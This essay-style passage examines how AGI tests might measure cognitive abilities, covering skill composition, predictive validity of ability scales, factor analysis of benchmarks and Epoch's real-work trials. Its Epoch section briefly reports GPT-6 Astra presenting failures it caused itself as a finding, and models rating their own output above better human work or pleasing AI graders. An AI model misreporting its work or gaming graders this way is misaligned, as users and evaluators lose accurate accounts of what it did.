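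There is some evidence for a general ability to combine skills. After Yuan and colleagues trained a model to combine string functions, it solved 35% of the harder Countdown problems without having practised combining steps in that game, though it first had to know the game's basic steps. But if one general ability explained all combining, it should work with any pair of skills. *When Skills Fail to Compose* reports that after extra training on one set of failing combinations, a small model scored 90.4% on the pairs it had practised but 10.4% when a new skill came first. Combining in that model looked more like a set of separately learned pairings than one general ability. Larger models may have something more general, and an AGI test would have to measure it.

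Testers can estimate how often a system fails without trying every combination. Suppose they draw combinations at random from a stated pool and score each as a pass or a fail. A system that fails 1% of the pool would pass 300 of these tests in a row only about 5% of the time. So 300 straight passes are good evidence of a failure rate below 1%, whether the pool contains 1,013 combinations or ten billion.

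The method has two weaknesses. A failure rate of 1% in a pool of ten billion still leaves 100 million failures, and they may all involve the same missing ability. The testers also have to decide what goes into the pool and how often each combination should appear, a choice that a fixed list was supposed to remove.

Testing every pair doesn't solve this. Ten abilities make only 45 pairs, but a system that can keep track of only two partial results might pass all 45 tests and fail all 120 sets of three. Testers also can't safely assume that a system that succeeds on short combinations will succeed on longer ones. When Park and colleagues gave their smallest model 32 attempts at each Countdown problem, it found at least one correct answer to all the problems with three numbers and 94% of those with four, the sizes it had been trained on. It did so for only 68% of problems with five numbers and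 41% of those with six. A tester would have to try long combinations as well as short ones and report how quickly success declines.

DeepMind's framework covers combination through its two composite faculties, problem solving and social cognition. Its eight building blocks allow 247 combinations of two or more, and instead of testing each one, Burnell and colleagues choose two broad situations in which people use many faculties together. Problem solving, for example, requires a system to understand a problem, find relevant knowledge, divide the problem into smaller goals, plan and carry out the plan. Social cognition includes cooperation, negotiation and persuasion. This tests the combinations that matter in practice, and comparing the system with people sets a reasonable pass mark, since people also fail at many combinations.

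Burnell and colleagues concede that nobody could list every type of problem that people can solve, so they name several important ones, including mathematics, common sense and scientific discovery. Testers would have to choose problems within each type and replace those that models learn to solve. The list has ten fixed headings, but at least one of them covers an open-ended set of tasks.

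## Whether a few scores predict performance on new tasks

Nobody can test every combination of abilities, so a fixed list of abilities can replace an open-ended set of tests only if scores on the list predict how a system will do on other tasks. Psychologists call this predictive validity, meaning how well a test predicts another result the tester cares about. Universities, for example, use admissions tests because the scores roughly predict students' later grades.

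Researchers measure predictive validity by using some tasks to work out a rule for predicting success, then checking the rule on held-out tasks, which were not used to make it. The check is easy to pass if the held-out tasks are more questions from the same benchmark, and harder if they come from a new one. It is hardest if they are ordinary work that nobody designed as a test, and a claim of AGI depends on passing this version.

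The total score on a battery predicts little about performance on new tasks. DeepSeek-R1 scored 79.8% on AIME, an American mathematics contest for school students. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) point out in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* that this average gives the same forecast for the easiest question in the contest as for the hardest, and that it poorly predicts results on other mathematics tests. The results of their alternative method, which *Nature* published in 2026, are the best evidence so far that a short list of scores can predict performance better than a total does.

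### Rating what a question demands

Before rating models, Zhou and colleagues rate the questions using 18 rubrics they wrote, each for one kind of demand a question can make, with levels from 0 (none) to 5 or above. In the Sally-Anne task, for example, Sally leaves her marble in a basket, Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away, and the test-taker has to say where Sally will look for it. The task might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning. A puzzle about what follows from statements like "all A are B" might rate 4 for logical reasoning and 0 for understanding other minds.

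| Type of scale | What the scales cover |
|---|---|
| Abilities (11) | Attention and searching; understanding language; expressing oneself; learning concepts; spotting relevant information; critical thinking; knowing what one does not know; understanding other minds; logical, quantitative and spatial reasoning |
| Knowledge (5) | Natural, social, applied and formal sciences; everyday customs |
| Features of the question (2) | How unusual it is; how much work it contains |

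Another measure, from 0 to 100, records how hard the answer is to guess, because a multiple-choice question is easier than an open one that requires the same thinking.

The abilities come from an earlier list of 14 that drew on human psychology, animal cognition and AI. Zhou and colleagues dropped hearing because it does not apply to language models. They also think working memory and processing speed reveal little about machines, although these two make up a fifth of the AGI Score.

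The language model GPT-4o applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 63 tasks, producing 289,944 ratings. Its ratings agreed well with those of human raters. The researchers then had 15 language models answer the questions and plotted each model's success rate against the level of demand on each scale. A model's ability on a scale is the level at which it succeeds half the time. If a model answers 85% of questions correctly at level 2, 65% at level 3 and 35% at level 4, its ability is about 3.5.

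A model may fail a question that needs little logic because the question also needs a lot of chemistry, so the researchers have to limit which questions count towards each curve. The 18 abilities form the model's profile. Unlike a factor score, the profile does not change when someone adds other models to the study.

### One prediction, step by step

Zhou and colleagues illustrate the method with four scales:

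| Scale | System's ability | Question's demand | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| Second | 2 | 4 | −2 |
| Third | 4 | 1 | +3 |
| Fourth | 2 | 0 | +2 |

The system is predicted to fail the question because it is two levels short on the second ability, though it has more than enough of the other three. A total score would have predicted success, because the system's average ability is 2.25 and the question's average demand is 1.25.

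To turn a shortfall into a probability, suppose that the chance of success on a scale is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−1.5(a − d)))

where a is the ability, d is the demand, and 1.5 is an invented figure for how steeply the curve falls. A shortfall of two levels gives a probability of about 5%. If the system's second ability rose from 2 to 4, the probability would be 50%, and at 5 it would be 82%. Improving any of the other three abilities would make almost no difference.

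This calculation assumes that a strength can't make up for a weakness, but it sometimes can. For example, a model that has memorized the answer to a puzzle doesn't need to reason about it. Zhou and colleagues therefore get better predictions from an "assessor", a small program that learns from a model's past answers which combinations of demands lead it to fail.

### How accurate the predictions are

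Zhou and colleagues compared the assessor with two other ways of predicting whether a model would answer a question correctly. One predicted success from an embedding, a list of numbers representing the question's text. The other trained a language model to make the prediction directly. The assessor did better than both, especially on tasks and benchmarks it had not been trained on. The other methods probably learned features of the wording that were specific to familiar benchmarks, while a demand such as "needs level 3 logic" means the same thing on any benchmark.

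Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary by some of the researchers, reports about 88% accuracy in predicting performance on new tasks, for models including GPT-4o. How impressive this is depends on how often the model succeeds. If it answers 80% of the questions correctly, always predicting success would be 80% accurate without any knowledge of the model's abilities. An accuracy of 88% would then reduce the mistakes from 20 to 12 per 100 predictions.

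Some of the accuracy also comes from factors that are not cognitive primitives. Zhou and colleagues say that the unusualness of a question, the amount of work in it and the difficulty of guessing the answer account for an important share of the predictability of success. For example, ten simple additions are much harder than one if a single mistake means failure, although they require no more mathematical ability. Measuring these factors improves the predictions because it separates this kind of difficulty from a lack of ability, but their contribution also means that the 11 abilities do not predict success by themselves.

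The method needs many test questions. A profile summarizes thousands of answers, although a smaller sample that left out most questions with redundant demands gave consistent results. *Scales++* (2025) applies the same idea to other benchmarks, using 16 of the scales to choose a small set of questions that represents a whole benchmark. This works to the extent that questions with the same demands are interchangeable.

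The unfamiliar benchmarks still consisted of questions with answers that someone could mark, and the models were all language models from 2025 or earlier. The study is therefore good evidence that a short list of scales can predict results on other tests, but weak evidence about whether it can predict performance in ordinary work. It also does not show which list is right, since a different set of scales might predict equally well.

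### One factor behind many benchmarks

The general scales predict which questions a given model will answer correctly. Factor analysis, which explains correlations among scores with a few unobserved variables, helps show whether models that do well on some benchmarks also do well on others.

In 2023 Ryan Burnell, who later led Google DeepMind's work on the ten faculties, and three colleagues applied factor analysis to the results of 29 language models on 27 tasks. Three factors, which they called reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling, explained most of the differences between models. They suggested that testers could use fewer benchmarks by choosing tasks for each factor. In 2024 David Ilić and Gilles Gignac analysed 591 models on 12 tests and found one strong general factor and a smaller one for knowledge and reading. Models with more parameters, the adjustable numbers inside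 a network, tended to score higher on the general factor, but the gains shrank as models grew.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, did a related analysis in late 2025. Greg Burnham found one dominant dimension across its benchmarks and a smaller one that distinguished Anthropic's Claude models, which were strong at long computer tasks and relatively weak at vision and mathematics. He asked whether the dominant dimension meant that skills generalize well or that developers were working on every benchmark at once.

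The second explanation would produce the same statistics. Suppose two unrelated skills each correlate at 0.8 with the scale of a model's training, because companies that spend more also collect more examples of both. The two skills will then correlate at 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and factor analysis will find a strong common factor even though neither skill helps the other. Researchers could check by calculating the correlation with training scale held constant:

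(r − ab) / √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

where r is the correlation between the skills, and a and b are their correlations with scale. If r is 0.64, the result is zero. If r is 0.8, the result is 0.44, so something besides scale must connect the skills. The leading companies rarely publish how much computing power they used, which makes the check hard to apply to the models that matter most. The 591 models in the 2024 analysis raise another difficulty, because many openly available models are modified copies of a few others, so they are not 591 independent pieces of evidence.

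Some direct evidence suggests that the general factor has several causes. Zhou and colleagues found that a model's scores on the knowledge scales depended mostly on its size. Models trained to write out long chains of reasoning gained most in logic, mathematics, learning concepts and understanding other minds. A company could therefore improve one group of abilities without doing much for the other. This is easier to explain if the general factor reflects developers improving many abilities together than if it is a single ability.

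Someone who only wants to rank models may not need to know what causes the general factor. A factor that comes from training budgets will predict which model does better on a new benchmark as long as developers keep training in the same way. It becomes unreliable when one company starts to train differently, and a high score on it never shows that a model has a general capacity for new tasks.

### Two models with the same index

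Epoch combines many benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which hides some differences between models. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee, 2026) reports overall scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. On software engineering alone, Astra scored 164 and Fable 167.

In autumn 2026 Epoch compared the index with a test closer to a real job. It gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, including designing graphics, planning research and drafting short articles (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Epoch judged the results by the standards it applies to its employees, and scored each model by the share of those requirements it met. According to Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, a score of 100% would mean that a company could safely hand over the task. In this test,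 Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, which have similar index scores, both scored 65%.

A benchmark would not easily detect these mistakes. In one pilot experiment, Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then reported the failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. Fable was given many examples of Epoch's graphic style but produced a cluttered chart.

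The next round had different results. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reported in November that none of six models met the employee standard, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which were roughly tied at the top of the index. Fable averaged 82% on the work tasks and Astra 65%. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble identifying the key findings.

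The 17-point gap may be partly luck, because the study has only 11 tasks. If the difference between the two models had a standard deviation of 25 points across tasks, the average difference would have a standard error of 25/√11, or about 7.5 points. The gap would then be a little over two standard errors, so the difference is probably real, but the estimate of its size is very imprecise. The tasks also come from a single employer with its own style.

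But an index can be a good guide to models in general and still fail on a pair like this. Suppose index scores and work scores correlate at 0.9 across all the models of the past few years, and the current leaders are so close that their index scores vary only a fifth as much. If the relationship is otherwise the same, the correlation among the leaders is

(0.9 × 0.2) / √(1 − 0.9² + 0.9² × 0.2²) ≈ 0.38

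so the index would say little about which leading model is better at work. Most of the published correlations include old and weak models, which makes them look more useful for judging a claim of AGI than they are.

Users' opinions also differ from the benchmark results. *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026), by the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz, collects reactions to GPT-6.2 Astra. Most were negative, although people with hard mathematical problems liked the model. It also came first on TasteVal, a benchmark for "research taste", though Mowshowitz suspects the benchmark measures something closer to experimental design. Self-selected comments are weak evidence, but like Epoch's result, they suggest that a model can solve extremely hard problems and still have trouble working out what the user wants.

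Burnell and colleagues at DeepMind say that cognitive tests are no substitute for testing a system on the work it will do. They expect their profiles to explain failures and help developers fix them, and they rely on tests of real work to predict economic effects. This division is sensible, but in making it they concede that a list of faculties does not yet predict the results most people care about.

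### Tasks that nobody can mark automatically

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) think the problem is getting worse, with a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks whose success is easy to verify and on open-ended ones. In their first test of open-ended work, AI agents wrote research papers, and expert reviewers rejected them. Hong and colleagues found the same pattern in the October round at Epoch, where the models did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks that required judgement or learning a style from examples.

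One likely cause is how developers train models. Reinforcement learning is easiest to use on tasks where a program can check the answer, and benchmark makers prefer the same kind of task because it is easy to mark. If training improves performance on these tasks fastest, scores on them will increasingly overstate how well a model does elsewhere. A fixed list of primitives has the same problem, because most of its items would be short tasks with clear answers.

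The evidence that the gap is growing is weaker than the evidence that it exists. Showing growth would require measuring performance on both kinds of task repeatedly and on comparable scales. Performance on open-ended tasks is also improving quickly. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents paid freelance projects, such as architecture, video and web design, and human judges decide whether each result is as good as a professional's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* (2026) reports that the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects when the index began and that Claude Fable 5 has since reached 15.8%.

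These figures also show why it may be hard to predict success at work from a score on a list. A reader of Hong and colleagues' article noted that GPT-5 completed only 1.7% of the freelance projects, although its AGI Score is 57%. Suppose a project has 20 independent requirements and the client rejects it if any is missing. A system that meets each requirement 82% of the time will complete about 2% of such projects, and raising that rate to 91% will increase completions to about 15%. A modest improvement on each requirement can therefore produce a large increase in the share of projects completed, which a forecast based on weaker systems would miss.

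Testers could include open-ended tasks in a list if marking them well didn't take so much of experts' time. For now it does, so the tests are small and their results are imprecise. Using AI as the judge would save time, but in Epoch's November study the models rated their own output above better human work. Mowshowitz likewise thinks Astra is good at producing what an AI grader will like, even when the user wanted something else.

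### When the list becomes a training target

Once a list is public and companies want to pass it, they will train for it, which Hong and colleagues compare to teaching a high-school student to the SAT. This training reduces the list's predictive validity. Before publication, a model that scores ten points higher on the list might typically score eight points higher on other tasks. After companies start to practise the listed items, a ten-point gain might bring only two points elsewhere, and anyone who used the old relationship would overestimate the new models.

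Burnell and colleagues propose keeping the questions private but, as with open-ended batteries, this does not prevent practice on questions of the same type. Zhou and colleagues' scale for unusualness can help detect the effects of practice. If a model answers common types of question correctly but fails unusual ones whose other demands are the same, familiarity probably contributed to its success.

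Someone who believes in cognitive primitives can also reply that training a model on the listed abilities is harmless if the list is right. A student who practises every skill a job requires has learned the job. If all other abilities are built from the listed ones, and training improves the listed abilities themselves, the gains will carry over to other tasks. They will not carry over if the list leaves something out or if the model has learned only to pass the tests.

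Testers can find out which has happened by keeping a second, changing set of tasks that aren't on the list and checking whether gains on the list still predict gains on that set. The fixed list then depends on fresh tasks, but the second set could be much smaller than a battery because it only has to check the list's predictions, not rank every model. Epoch's work tasks could serve as this second set. Epoch has already removed one of them, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 usually does it acceptably on the first attempt.

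### Abilities that no human list contains

AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, has a skill with no human counterpart. It would score close to zero on any list of human abilities, and nobody could have predicted its success from that score.

If AGI means matching the breadth and level of a human adult, additional abilities do not count against a system, so a list can be complete without them. Its predictions can still be wrong. A system may succeed at a human task where the list predicts failure, because it completes the task without using the listed abilities. A system may also fail where the list predicts success. Early chatbots miscounted the letters in the word "strawberry", which a child can count, because they received words as tokens rather than separate letters. A rubric written with people in mind would rate the question as very easy, since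 no list of human abilities includes what makes it hard for the machine.

If a system keeps failing questions that it should pass according to its profile, and those questions have something in common, the shared feature is a candidate for a new scale. For early chatbots, one candidate would have been whether a question depends on the spelling of words. That scale would have improved predictions for them, but it describes a peculiarity of how language models read and would be a poor candidate for a basic part of intelligence.

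### Whether a list that grows is still a list

Zhou and colleagues designed their method so that others could add scales, and labelled their rubrics version 1.0. *Recent progress on the science of evaluations*, a post by one of the study's co-authors, anticipates scales for propensities, meaning what a system tends to do rather than what it can do. If testers may keep adding items, a list could become as open-ended as the test batteries it was meant to replace.

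A battery and an extensible list of scales still grow for different reasons. A battery needs new tasks whenever models solve its existing ones, even if the new tasks require no new abilities. In the same situation, an extensible list needs harder questions on its existing scales, and it needs a new scale only when those fail to predict success on some kind of task. Old scales stay in use, so results from different years remain comparable. Zhou and colleagues put every demand from 5 upwards into one category in their rubrics, although they say that their scales have no upper limit and so cannot saturate. Someone will therefore have to write the higher levels as models reach them.

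The difference matters only if testers follow a strict rule for adding scales. A reasonable rule is to add a scale only if it improves predictions for more than one kind of system, on held-out tasks that nobody used to devise the scale. Without the requirement of more than one kind of system, the list would fill up with peculiarities of particular systems, such as how they handle spelling. Testers could also remove a scale if predictions were just as good without it, which makers of test batteries have little reason to do.

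Passing an extensible list of scales cannot settle a claim of AGI, since the next unfamiliar task may require another scale. But the rate of additions would be evidence about whether a finite basis exists. Suppose testers bring in a hundred new kinds of task each year, and to cover them have to add six scales in the first year, three in the second and one in the third. That would suggest that the list is approaching a finite basis, at least for the kinds of tasks people bring to it. If every year required six more, the list would be a test battery whose items stay useful for longer than usual. Nobody appears to have published such a count.
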